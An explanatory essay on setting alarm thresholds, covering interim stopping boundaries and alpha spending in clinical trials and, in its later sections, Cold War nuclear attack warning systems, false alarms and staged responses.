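At each planned check, or "look", the committee compares the results with a stopping boundary, which is the trial's threshold. When the boundary is for benefit, a false alarm means declaring a useless treatment effective, and a miss means failing to recognise an effective one. Statisticians call the detection rate "power".

### Why each look adds false alarms

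The usual signal is z, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error (roughly, the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce). If the treatment does nothing, z follows a standard bell curve and falls outside ±1.96 in 5% of trials. This 5% is called two-sided because the false alarms are split evenly between results for and against the treatment.

Suppose a committee checks a trial's results after each fifth of the data comes in and stops the trial as soon as z is outside ±1.96. Out of 10,000 trials of useless treatments, it would stop 500 at the first look and about 330, 240, 190 and 160 more at the next four, for a total of about 1,420, or 14%.

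| Number of evenly spaced looks at 5% | Chance of at least one false alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Five unrelated tests would give 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The real figure is lower because each look includes all the data from the looks before it. Let X₁ to X₅ be the standardised results from each fifth of the patients taken separately. The value of z at look k is then

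z_k = (X₁ + … + X_k) / √k

The correlation between the results at an earlier look j and a later look k is √(j/k). Between the fourth and fifth looks it is 0.89, so the fifth seldom produces an alarm that the fourth did not, and each extra look adds fewer false alarms than the one before.

To get the exact figure, statisticians follow the running total S = X₁ + … + X_k through the trials that have not yet stopped. If g_k(s) describes how common each total s is among them when look k arrives, then g₁ is the standard bell curve φ and

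g_k(s) = ∫ g_{k−1}(u) φ(s − u) du

where u runs from −1.96√(k − 1) to 1.96√(k − 1), the range in which a trial continues. The area of g_k beyond ±1.96√k is the chance of a first false alarm at look k. Adding the five areas gives 14.2%. If a committee could go on looking forever, a false alarm would be certain sooner or later.

### Three boundaries for five looks

The theory of repeated testing began with work on weapons. In 1943 Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed a test that allowed engineers to check results after every observation. The US military restricted access to his report for two years, according to Stata's manual. Wald's test set no maximum sample size. Checking after every patient is impractical in most trials, so medical statisticians developed boundaries for trials that check the data only a few times.

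Stuart Pocock published the first widely used set in 1977. He kept the same boundary at every look and raised it until the total false-alarm rate came back down to 5%, which for five looks takes a z of 2.41. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary in 1979 that starts very high and falls as data accumulate. For five looks it is

boundary at look k = 2.04 × √(5/k)

A third rule, which John Haybittle and Richard Peto suggested separately in the 1970s, is simpler. The committee stops early only for a z beyond 3, and tests at the ordinary 1.96 at the end. (Some committees use 3.29 instead of 3, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.001.)

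| Look | Share of data | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

The first two rules have a total false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. The rate for Haybittle–Peto is about 5.3%. Most users ignore the excess, though raising the final boundary slightly above 1.96 would correct it. Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's rules belong to a single family, according to Stata's *gsbounds* documentation. One parameter controls how steeply the boundary falls, so a designer can choose a boundary between the two.

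The choice affects how early a trial can stop and how many patients it may need. The next table gives values calculated for five looks at a trial that would need 1,000 patients to have 90% power with a single test at the end. The last two columns assume that the treatment works as well as the designers expected.

| Boundary | Power with 1,000 patients | Maximum patients for 90% power | Average patients used | Chance of stopping by look 2 |
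| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pocock | 83% | 1,207 | 685 | 47% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 89% | 1,026 | 750 | 13% |
| Haybittle–Peto | 90% | 1,000 | 780 | 19% |

Pocock's boundary gives the best chance of an early answer, but the sponsor must be ready to recruit a fifth more patients. A final z of 2.2 would be a success in an ordinary trial (p = 0.03) but is a failure with Pocock's boundary, purely because the committee looked at the data earlier. With O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, the repeated looks add only 26 patients, and the final boundary is close to 1.96. According to Stata's manual, O'Brien and Fleming's method is popular with researchers who want to stop very early only on the strongest evidence.

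All three rules allow about the same number of false alarms but spread them differently over the trial. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary allows hardly any early on, when few data have been collected and stopping by mistake would leave doctors with the least information.

### Looks at irregular times

The boundaries above assume that the looks are evenly spaced and that the designers fixed their number beforehand. In practice, committees meet when their members are free, and the timing of deaths is unpredictable. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this problem in 1983 by treating the tolerated error as a budget. The designers choose in advance how much of it the trial may have spent by any point, and the statisticians calculate each boundary when the look takes place.

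Let t be the share of the planned information that has accumulated. In a trial that measures survival, this is the number of deaths so far divided by the planned number. Let α be the total one-sided error, meaning the chance of falsely declaring a benefit. A two-sided 5% corresponds to an α of 0.025 on each side. The two standard spending functions are

O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z* / √t)

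Pocock type: α(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1) × t)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and z* is the value that the curve exceeds with probability α/2. For an α of 0.025, z* is 2.241. Both functions start at 0 and reach α when t is 1.

Suppose a trial plans to continue until 400 patients have died, and the committee happens to meet after 120 and 280 deaths. At the first meeting t is 0.3, and 2.241 divided by √0.3 is 4.09. The O'Brien–Fleming formula then allows a total error of about 0.00004, which gives a boundary of 3.93. At the second meeting t is 0.7 and the formula allows a total of 0.0074. The first meeting used 0.00004 of this, so the statisticians choose the boundary that makes the chance of a first false alarm at this meeting equal to the remaining 0.0073.

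| Deaths | t | Total error spent | New error spent | Boundary for z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 0.3 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 3.93 |
| 280 | 0.7 | 0.0074 | 0.0073 | 2.44 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 0.0250 | 0.0176 | 2.00 |

The Pocock formula would have spent 0.0104 at the first meeting, more than 200 times as much, and set the first boundary at 2.31.

If the committee needs another meeting at 340 deaths, the statisticians can calculate a boundary for it without changing the earlier ones. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), draft guidance from ICH, the body through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, mentions committee calendars as a reason to allow this flexibility. But the timing must not depend on the results. If a committee arranges to look again next month because z was just below the boundary, the extra look adds another opportunity for a false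 alarm, and the spending function no longer guarantees the limit.

### Stopping for harm

The boundary for harm need not mirror the boundary for benefit. If a committee wrongly stops a trial of a new drug for harm, patients may lose a useful treatment, but if it waits too long, people in the trial die. Wrongly stopping for benefit may lead doctors to give a useless drug to a great many people, and other researchers may not repeat the trial. Most designers therefore require stronger evidence to stop for benefit than for harm. They might, for example, use O'Brien and Fleming's boundary for benefit and Pocock's for harm. At the second of five looks, the trial would then stop for benefit if z reached 3.23 and for harm if it fell to −2.41.

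The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows why trials need a separate threshold for harm. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress these beats, reasonably assuming that this would save lives. The trial's designers were confident enough of this to plan a one-sided test, for benefit only. The monitoring board added a threshold for harm before it had seen results by group.

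In April 1989 the board recommended stopping two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months of follow-up, 33 of the 730 patients on these drugs had died of an irregular heartbeat or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of the 725 on placebo. Deaths from all causes totaled 56 on the drugs and 22 on placebo.

A simple comparison of the 33 and the 9 gives a z of about 3.7 in the direction of harm, which is beyond both Pocock's boundary and Haybittle and Peto's. But the trial was still at an early stage, and O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is 4.56 at the first of five looks. A committee that applied that boundary strictly to harm would have continued giving patients the drugs.

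Setting the harm boundary very low also had a drawback. Doctors were already using the drugs widely, so a faint sign of harm might not have persuaded them to stop, and an inconclusive trial would have left the practice in place. This argument is much weaker for a new drug that nobody can yet prescribe, because stopping the trial is enough to protect patients.

### Stopping for futility

A committee may also stop a trial because it is unlikely to show a benefit. CAST's test of its third drug, moricizine, ended this way. The researchers continued the test until 1991, when 17 of 665 patients had died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on the drug, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it. They calculated that even if the long-term part of the trial ran to the end, it had less than an 8% chance of showing that moricizine improved survival.

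Futility rules can be binding or non-binding. Some trials of useless treatments look bad halfway but would, by luck, end in a false positive if they continued. A binding rule always stops those trials, which removes some false alarms, so the designers can lower the boundary for benefit a little and keep the false-alarm rate within 5%. The committee must then obey the rule, because the rate can exceed 5% if it lets one of those trials continue.

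With a non-binding rule, the designers set the benefit boundary as if no trial would ever stop for futility. The committee can then use its judgment about whether to stop for futility without raising the false-alarm rate. According to Stata's manual, this requires a slightly larger sample. ICH recommends non-binding rules because the decision usually also depends on safety and on outcomes other than the main one. This seems a good trade-off for most triggers that people operate, since the limit on false alarms still holds if somebody departs from the rule for a good reason.

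### An early stop for benefit

In 2022 a small trial of a COVID-19 treatment crossed its boundary for benefit but did not convince regulators. The US company Veru was testing sabizabulin in hospital patients at high risk of respiratory failure, and assigned two patients to the drug for each one assigned to placebo. It planned to enrol 210 patients and to do one interim analysis, after the first 150.

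At that look, 19 of the 94 sabizabulin patients with a known outcome had died within 60 days (20%), compared with 23 of the 51 on placebo (45%). The risk of death was 55% lower with sabizabulin (p = 0.0042). With 150 of 210 patients, t is 0.71, and the threshold under an O'Brien–Fleming spending function is a two-sided p-value of 0.016. The result was well below that threshold, and in April 2022 the committee recommended stopping the trial.

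Veru asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for an emergency authorisation. The agency's outside advisers voted 8 to 5 against it in November 2022, and the FDA declined the request in March 2023. The trial was small, and the death rate in the placebo group troubled reviewers because it was much higher than they expected for such patients at the time. If the placebo patients were unusually ill or unlucky, the drug would look better than it was.

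The boundary had worked as designed, since a useless drug would seldom produce a p-value of 0.0042. But the FDA also had to judge how many lives the drug would save and at what risk, and 42 deaths are a weak basis for that.

### Overstated benefits

The main objection to stopping early is that it exaggerates how well treatments work, partly because only trials with large enough estimates cross the boundary. In a trial with five looks, O'Brien and Fleming's boundary and 90% power, the average z at the second look is 2.08 if the treatment works exactly as well as its designers expected. The trial stops at that look only if z is above 3.23, so any trial that stops there must show a benefit at least 1.55 times the true one. That minimum is 3.1 times at the first look and only 1.04 times at the third.

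An early review, *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (2005), covered 143 such trials. Half had stopped after 66 or fewer patients had died or had another event the trial was counting. The typical trial reported that treatment cut the risk almost in half, and trials with fewer events reported larger benefits. In 94% of the trials, the published article left out at least one basic item, such as the planned sample size or whether a stopping rule had informed the decision to stop.

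*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. Relative risk is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times that in the matching trials (95% interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the matching trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the trials that stopped early would typically show a 43% reduction. For 39 of the 63 questions, the matching trials taken together did not show a significant benefit.

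Having a formal stopping rule did not help once Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events. The large differences occurred in trials with fewer than 500 events.

Berry, Carlin and Connor replied in the same journal that early stopping does not substantively bias estimates of treatment effects. Berry was president and part owner of a company that designs adaptive trials, and Connor worked there. Berry and Viele defended this view in a later podcast, arguing that bias should be calculated as an average over every trial a design could produce, not only the successful ones.

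A related problem is that comparing trials that stopped early with trials that ran to the end exaggerates how much early stopping inflates the benefit. If ten identical trials tested a drug that reduces deaths by 20%, chance alone might make their results vary between no reduction and 40%. If the trials with the best results stopped early, they would average more than 20% and the others less, so the gap between the two groups would be larger than the error in the stopped trials. When Bassler and colleagues instead compared the stopped trials with all trials of the same question, including the stopped ones, the ratio rose from 0.71 to 0.85. The share of questions without a significant benefit fell from 62% to 25%.

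A simulation avoids this problem because the researchers know the true effect. In *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, Liu and Garrison (2022) simulated a million trials modelled on a typical one that had stopped early, with about 500 patients and one interim look at the data. They assumed that half of new drugs do nothing, that most of the rest have modest benefits and that 5% do harm.

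| Simulated trials with a significant benefit | Typical number of events | Observed reduction in risk | True reduction in risk | Typical overstatement (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small trial, stopped early | 72 | 55% | 39% | 15 |
| Small trial, run to the end | 194 | 32% | 27% | 5 |
| Large trial, stopped early | 588 | 28% | 26% | 2 |

The figures are medians, so the last column is not exactly the difference between the two before it. In the simulation, the drug was actually harmful in only 0.6% of the small trials that stopped early. Stopping early therefore rarely led to approval of a harmful drug, but it often made a good drug look more effective than it was.

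A stricter boundary did little to correct this. Raising it from 2 to 3 reduced the typical overstatement only from 15.7 to 14.5 points, and a boundary of 4 still left 11.1 points, because a higher threshold selects for lucky trials as well as stronger drugs. The number of events mattered most. Liu and Garrison found that it took about 250 events to bring the overstatement below five points, whether or not the trial had stopped early. A designer who wants to know the size of an effect should therefore set a minimum amount of data before the first look rather than rely on a high threshold.

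Berry and colleagues are right about a research programme as a whole, in which disappointing trials offset lucky ones. But a doctor or regulator looking at a single trial stopped early for benefit knows that it is one of the successful ones, and if it recorded few events, its estimate is probably too high. Bassler, Montori and colleagues (2013) argued in *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit* that the overestimate may be large in such trials. The sabizabulin trial recorded 42 deaths, far fewer than 250, but Liu and Garrison's correction does not apply to it directly because they based their assumptions on drugs that prevent heart attacks and strokes.

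The dispute still matters in practice. According to *When trials are stopped early*, a commentary for doctors, four pivotal trials in chronic kidney disease stopped early because interim results showed a benefit.

### Why committees treat boundaries as guides

A boundary usually covers one outcome, but the committee has to consider all of them. A drug may reduce heart attacks but cause bleeding, or help in the first months and then wear off. Patients' records also arrive late, so a result that crosses the boundary on the day of the meeting may no longer cross it once the missing data come in. ICH therefore wants sponsors to report both the analysis that led them to stop the trial and a later one with all the data, and to investigate any important difference.

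Stopping a trial early also ends the collection of safety data. ICH notes that the first look at the data often has to wait for a minimum number of patients or length of follow-up, for example in trials of preventive vaccines or of long-term drugs for conditions that don't threaten life. It expects trials to stop early for benefit only when both the size of the effect and the strength of the evidence are highly persuasive.

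Committees can use judgment without losing control of false alarms because some departures from the rule do not increase false claims of benefit. Continuing after z has crossed the benefit boundary cannot increase them, provided that the trial must still cross a later boundary to succeed. Stopping for harm before z reaches the harm boundary cannot increase them either, but declaring a benefit before z reaches the benefit boundary does. A committee can therefore wait longer than the rule requires before declaring a benefit, and can stop sooner for harm. While it waits to declare a benefit, however, patients in the comparison group go without a treatment that probably works.

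The committee makes recommendations to the sponsor, which decides whether to follow them. If the committee recommends stopping, the sponsor learns the key results. Otherwise, ICH wants the sponsor to continue the trial without seeing them. People who learn of a disappointing trend may recruit fewer patients or drop out, which may cause the trial to fail. Decisions can also reveal results. If a trial increases its sample size by a formula that depends on the effect so far, anyone who knows the formula and the new size can work out the effect. *FDA's Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials*, a trade summary, says the sponsor can guard against this by telling hospitals only that recruitment has not yet reached its target.

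### What regulators ask for

In its main guidance on these designs, issued in 2019, the FDA asks sponsors to control the chance of a wrong conclusion, estimate the effect reliably, specify the design completely in advance and protect the integrity of the trial. The guidance applies to stopping boundaries because it covers every "adaptive" design, meaning one that allows planned changes in response to accumulating data.

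ICH's draft of E20, endorsed for public comment in June 2025, follows similar principles and adds that an adaptive trial should not replace earlier research, such as proper studies of the dose. Sponsors must specify the rules for stopping early for benefit before the trial begins, and should use estimates that correct for the possibility of an early stop. The draft does not prescribe a particular stopping boundary. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the US release of the draft, is labelled "Not for implementation", and the 2019 guidance remains valid until regulators agree on a final text. ICH's assembly did not adopt E20 at its June 2026 meeting. The only final guideline that Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* lists from that meeting is on good clinical practice.

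Drug companies have complained that, under the draft ICH E20 guideline, justifying an adaptive design would take more effort than justifying an ordinary one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). ICH does accept that a carefully planned look for benefit or futility may add very little uncertainty, while changing several features of a trial at once may add a lot.

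The regulators' position on Bayesian designs is less settled. A Bayesian trial starts from a prior, a statement of how likely different effects are before any data come in, and updates it as results arrive. The committee might stop the trial when the probability that the treatment works exceeds 97.5%. Supporters point out that this probability means the same thing however many times anyone has checked the data, as long as the prior is right.

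The rate of false alarms among useless treatments still rises with each look. If the prior treats all effects as equally likely, a 97.5% probability of benefit is equivalent to a z above 1.96. With five looks, about 7% of trials of useless treatments would then falsely show a benefit, half the two-sided rate of 14%.

A sceptical prior counteracts this. Suppose the prior is centred on no effect and carries as much weight as a quarter of the planned data. It pulls the estimated effect halfway to zero after a quarter of the trial, but only a fifth of the way at the end. Like O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, it makes the stopping rule hardest to satisfy early on, and it also reduces the overstatement of the benefit. But a prior that borrows optimistic results from an earlier trial can make a false alarm more likely than using no prior information would.

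In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on using Bayesian methods for a trial's main conclusion, summarised in its *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026). The agency expects these methods to help sponsors determine futility or success earlier, among other uses. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, advises sponsors that the FDA will want explicit criteria for success, carefully justified priors and an advance calculation of how often the design would lead to a wrong conclusion. The FDA describes the prior as information from before the study, which at least gives reviewers something to check. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) prefers this description to calling the prior a subjective belief.

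ICH is more cautious. According to a note in its draft, the regulators have not fully harmonised their views on Bayesian designs, and broad use of these methods may not be justified in every situation. Where a sponsor borrows outside data, ICH asks for simulations in which those data conflict with the trial's own results. More generally, where a design's false-alarm rate can only be found by simulation, ICH suggests that sponsors may need 100,000 or more simulated trials for each scenario. That many would usually estimate a true rate of 2.5% to within about 0.1 percentage points.

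## Requiring a second signal and staging the response: nuclear attack warning

Officers watching for nuclear missiles have only minutes to act, whereas a trial committee can wait for missing records before it acts on a result. Nobody can recall a missile launched in error. During the Cold War, both the United States and the Soviet Union kept their sensors sensitive but made it hard for a single alarm to cause anything irreversible, partly by requiring a second signal of a different kind. They also staged their response, taking small, reversible steps on weak evidence and requiring stronger evidence for more serious ones.

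### The three conferences

In June 1980, false alarms sent American bomber crews to their aircraft twice in four days, and the Senate asked two of its members, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explains that satellites detected launches by the infrared glow of a missile's motor, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. False indications were routine because the sensors had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch, though not so sensitive that they overwhelmed the staff with irrelevant data.

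Four command posts evaluated the data. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, judged whether an attack was under way. The others were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, its backup in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. The four posts conferred in up to three stages, each bringing in more senior people.

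| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 | 0 |

Duty officers held about four display conferences a day in 1979 and twelve a day in early 1980. Most dealt with events that were clearly harmless or with adjustments to the sensors that might produce odd readings. Only 147 concerned a possible threat to North America, and there was one threat assessment for every 37 of those. Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference. (GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, lists a fifth threat assessment, on 6 June 1980.)

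*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, gives a longer series. Between 1977 and 1983, display conferences on possible threats rose from 43 a year to 255, and totalled 999. Only six threat assessments took place, none after 1980. Marsh attributes the increase in display conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. The number of first-stage conferences therefore rose about sixfold without more alarms being passed up. This was tolerable because a false alarm at this stage took up only a few minutes of a few officers' time.

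All of these alarms were false, as expected for such a rare event. For the same reason, nobody could measure the detection rate. The practical limit on false alarms at the first stage seems to have been how many the duty officers could handle.

### Confirmation by a different kind of sensor

NORAD normally wanted to see the same missiles on two kinds of sensor before it reported high confidence in an attack. Satellites detect the heat of the motor, and ground radars then track the missile. Military planners call this use of two physical effects "dual phenomenology". Reflected sunlight can cause a false detection by an infrared satellite but gives no radar echo. In October 1979 an old rocket body falling out of orbit looked like a missile on radar, but it had no burning motor for a satellite to detect.

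The benefit is easy to calculate if the two sensors' errors are independent. Suppose each gives 100 false indications a year, and each indication lasts five minutes. A false indication on the radar overlaps one on the satellite if the two start less than five minutes apart, in either order, which gives a window of ten minutes. With r for the number of false indications a year and t for their length in minutes,

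overlaps per year = r₁ × r₂ × (t₁ + t₂) / 525,600

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. The answer is 100 × 100 × 10 / 525,600, or 0.19. Two sensors that separately give 200 false indications a year would agree by chance about once in five years. Because the rates multiply, making both sensors so sensitive that each gives twice as many false indications would quadruple the overlaps. Resolving each indication in one minute instead of five would cut them by four-fifths.

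Marsh made a similar calculation but counted only alarms serious enough for a threat assessment, about one a year across all the sensors. She calculated that two would come within 27 minutes of each other once in 19,467 years. Alarms that close together would overlap for at least three minutes, the shortest time in which she thought the United States could launch. The interval is much longer than five years mainly because serious alarms are much rarer than false indications, and the formula multiplies the rates of the two alarms.

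Requiring a second sensor to confirm an attack raises the chance of missing a real one and leaves less time to respond. If each sensor would detect 95% of attacks and their failures were independent, both would detect the same attack only about 90% of the time. By Marsh's estimates, the second detection comes 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch. That leaves the president 17 to 21 minutes to decide if the missile comes from a Soviet silo, a flight of about 30 minutes, and at most three minutes if it comes from a submarine near the coast.

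The calculation also fails if one cause can produce both signals, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If 1 in 100 of the radar's false indications had a cause that also triggered one from the satellite, the system would produce one joint false alarm a year, five times as many as chance alone. In *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Barrett identifies two kinds of false alarm that a second sensor cannot screen out, those caused by a fault outside the sensors and those caused by a real event that both sensors register as an attack.

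A real event of this kind led to a threat assessment conference in March 1980. The Soviet Union had launched missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands as part of an exercise, and the computers projected a range of possible impact points for each. For one missile, the range included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a memo by a White House military aide (Odom, 1980). The conference ended five minutes later, when it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. By then SAC had changed its readiness, and the president's emergency command aircraft had begun to roll. Odom thought the officers could perhaps have avoided the conference but that calling it was prudent. A second sensor could have confirmed only that the missiles were real, but the officers needed to know where they would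 land.

### How false data got past the sensors

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack. Staff had been testing the computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and its data somehow reached the live display. The same picture appeared at SAC and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, and the president's command aircraft took off without him. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but there was no money for one. NORAD officers later said they had thought almost from the start that the alarm was very probably false.

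The June 1980 failure was in the system NORAD used to send its conclusions to other command posts. To check that its lines were working, NORAD continually sent these posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent the crews to their bombers and told them to start the engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. Then SAC's display showed missiles from Soviet silos, and the Pentagon's showed missiles from submarines.

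All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no attack, the numbers followed no pattern expected of one, and different posts' displays showed different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling the conference also triggered precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, then stayed up for several hours. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false data reappeared, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

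In both failures, false data entered the system after the sensors, so requiring two sensors gave no protection against it. A separate route for the data did help. Satellites and the radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles reported directly to all four command posts as well as to NORAD, so officers could compare the raw data with NORAD's version. SAC's rule for its bombers required no such comparison. It told the duty officer to alert the crews on any indication of attack, from any source.

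One false alarm from these months nearly reached the president, according to a memoir by Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, that the National Security Archive quotes. Gates writes that Odom called Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, at three in the morning and woke him to report 250 Soviet missiles on their way, then called back to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates this to November 1979, but the date is uncertain because the hour and the figure of 2,200 would also fit the chip failure of 3 June.

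### What the United States changed

NORAD built a test centre away from its live computers. It changed the line-check message so it no longer resembled an attack warning, and added checks that each outgoing message matched the data behind it. It also installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts, which it previously had no way of seeing.

SAC also raised its threshold by requiring its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed before alerting the crews. According to NORAD talking points published by the National Security Archive, the bombers' status would not change until NORAD had expressed enough confidence in the warning or direct sensor data had arrived. This was a sensible way to reduce false alarms because it added a quick, independent check.

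GAO told Congress in 1985 that the repairs to the chip, the test procedures and the test facilities had cost more than $16 million. It also found that false events had continued. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, had warned him to expect this, and relied on "human safeguards" to prevent anything irretrievable.

Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that the machines had failed, not the people, and that the United States had come nowhere near launching a nuclear war. They defended sending crews to the bombers because an aircraft on the ground has only minutes to escape and the crews could not attack without further orders from much higher up. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, was less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the same failure during a crisis or a Soviet missile test might have led to much more dangerous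 steps.

The early steps also carry a risk. A country that starts its bombers' engines can shut them off again, but the other side may be watching and could take the precaution as evidence of a coming attack. After the June alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether a false American alert could alarm Soviet officers and set off a chain reaction. An official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

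### The Soviet design: waiting for explosions

The Soviet Union put its main safeguard at the last stage. In the late 1960s it considered launching its missiles on the strength of a warning but chose to absorb an attack first and then retaliate. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the procedure from memoirs, interviews and a few documents:

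1. In peacetime the system is physically unable to carry a launch order to the missiles.
2. If the early-warning system raises an alarm and command centres validate it, the duty officer at the General Staff sets up a call between the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agree, they issue a "preliminary command". This connects the channels that could carry a launch order but does not launch anything.
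4. The General Staff waits for positive confirmation of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders may then order a launch, or decide not to. They might have let a single explosion pass as an accident.

Under this design, a false alarm could lead no further than the third step. A faulty chip or a patch of sunlight could also hardly trigger the second signal, as long as the explosion detectors worked independently of the warning system.

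Waiting would have meant losing most of the missiles. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. That was enough for retaliation, so the Soviet leadership had little reason to hurry. When enough of a force can survive an attack, launching late is only slightly worse than launching promptly, while launching by mistake is still catastrophic. If a mistaken launch is 99 times as bad as a late one, leaders should launch only when they are at least 99% sure. Early-warning data alone could rarely justify that much confidence.

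According to a former Soviet official whom Podvig interviewed in 2002, the designers also set a target of making an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Few organisations have stated so plainly how rare an error should be. But the target applied only to launches the leadership had not ordered, so it did not limit the risk that a false alarm would lead the leadership to order one. Experience could never confirm such a low probability, so the designers had to rely on calculation.

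The preliminary command also carried some risk, because it gave a reserve command post authority to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff. A communications system called Perimeter could then send the order directly to the silos by rocket. Soviet officials discussed making this step automatic, but Podvig finds that the system never operated that way. An accidental nuclear explosion and a breakdown in communications would therefore have been more dangerous if a false alarm had already led to a preliminary command.

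### September 1983 and January 1995

Lieutenant-Colonel Stanislav Petrov is usually credited with preventing a nuclear war on the night of 26 September 1983. He was the officer in charge at the Soviet satellite command centre when a satellite system, in service for less than a year, reported the launch of several missiles from the United States. He found no fault in the equipment, but the visual picture from the satellite showed no launch. He reported a false alarm, reasoning that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the new system was not yet reliable. Investigators later found that the system's software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

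Podvig thinks the danger in the Petrov incident is somewhat exaggerated. The alarm apparently passed automatically to the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly regularly, and there is no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act on it. If Petrov had been wrong and his superiors had believed the alarm, the procedure would have allowed them to issue a preliminary command and then wait for explosions, which would not have come. Petrov's judgment was correct and useful, but it was one of several safeguards.

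The argument's weak point is its assumption that Soviet leaders would have followed the procedure. They were technically able to launch before any explosion, and the autumn of 1983 was a tense time. Almost no written Soviet evidence on such incidents exists. A launch that night still seems very unlikely, but it can't be ruled out.

On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a research rocket rising from northern Norway. It was larger than any rocket previously launched from the site. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had probably not reached the radar's operators. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for communicating with commanders and authorising a launch. Many accounts treat this as the only time a national leader has considered retaliating against a false alarm.

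Podvig doubts this account. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin the day after. Even if he did use it, the normal procedure would have allowed him only to issue a preliminary command, and no account says that he did. There is good evidence for the radar's false alarm, but not for the story of a president deciding whether to launch.

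### How a crisis lowers the evidence required

American analysts distinguish two ways of launching before the enemy's warheads arrive. Under "launch under attack", leaders consider retaliating only after two kinds of sensor have reported missiles. Under "launch on warning", one kind is enough. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, assume that both countries use the stricter standard in calm periods and the looser one in a crisis. The looser standard gives leaders more time to decide, but makes a false alarm more likely to reach them. (Podvig uses "launch on warning" more broadly, for any launch based on warning data alone.)

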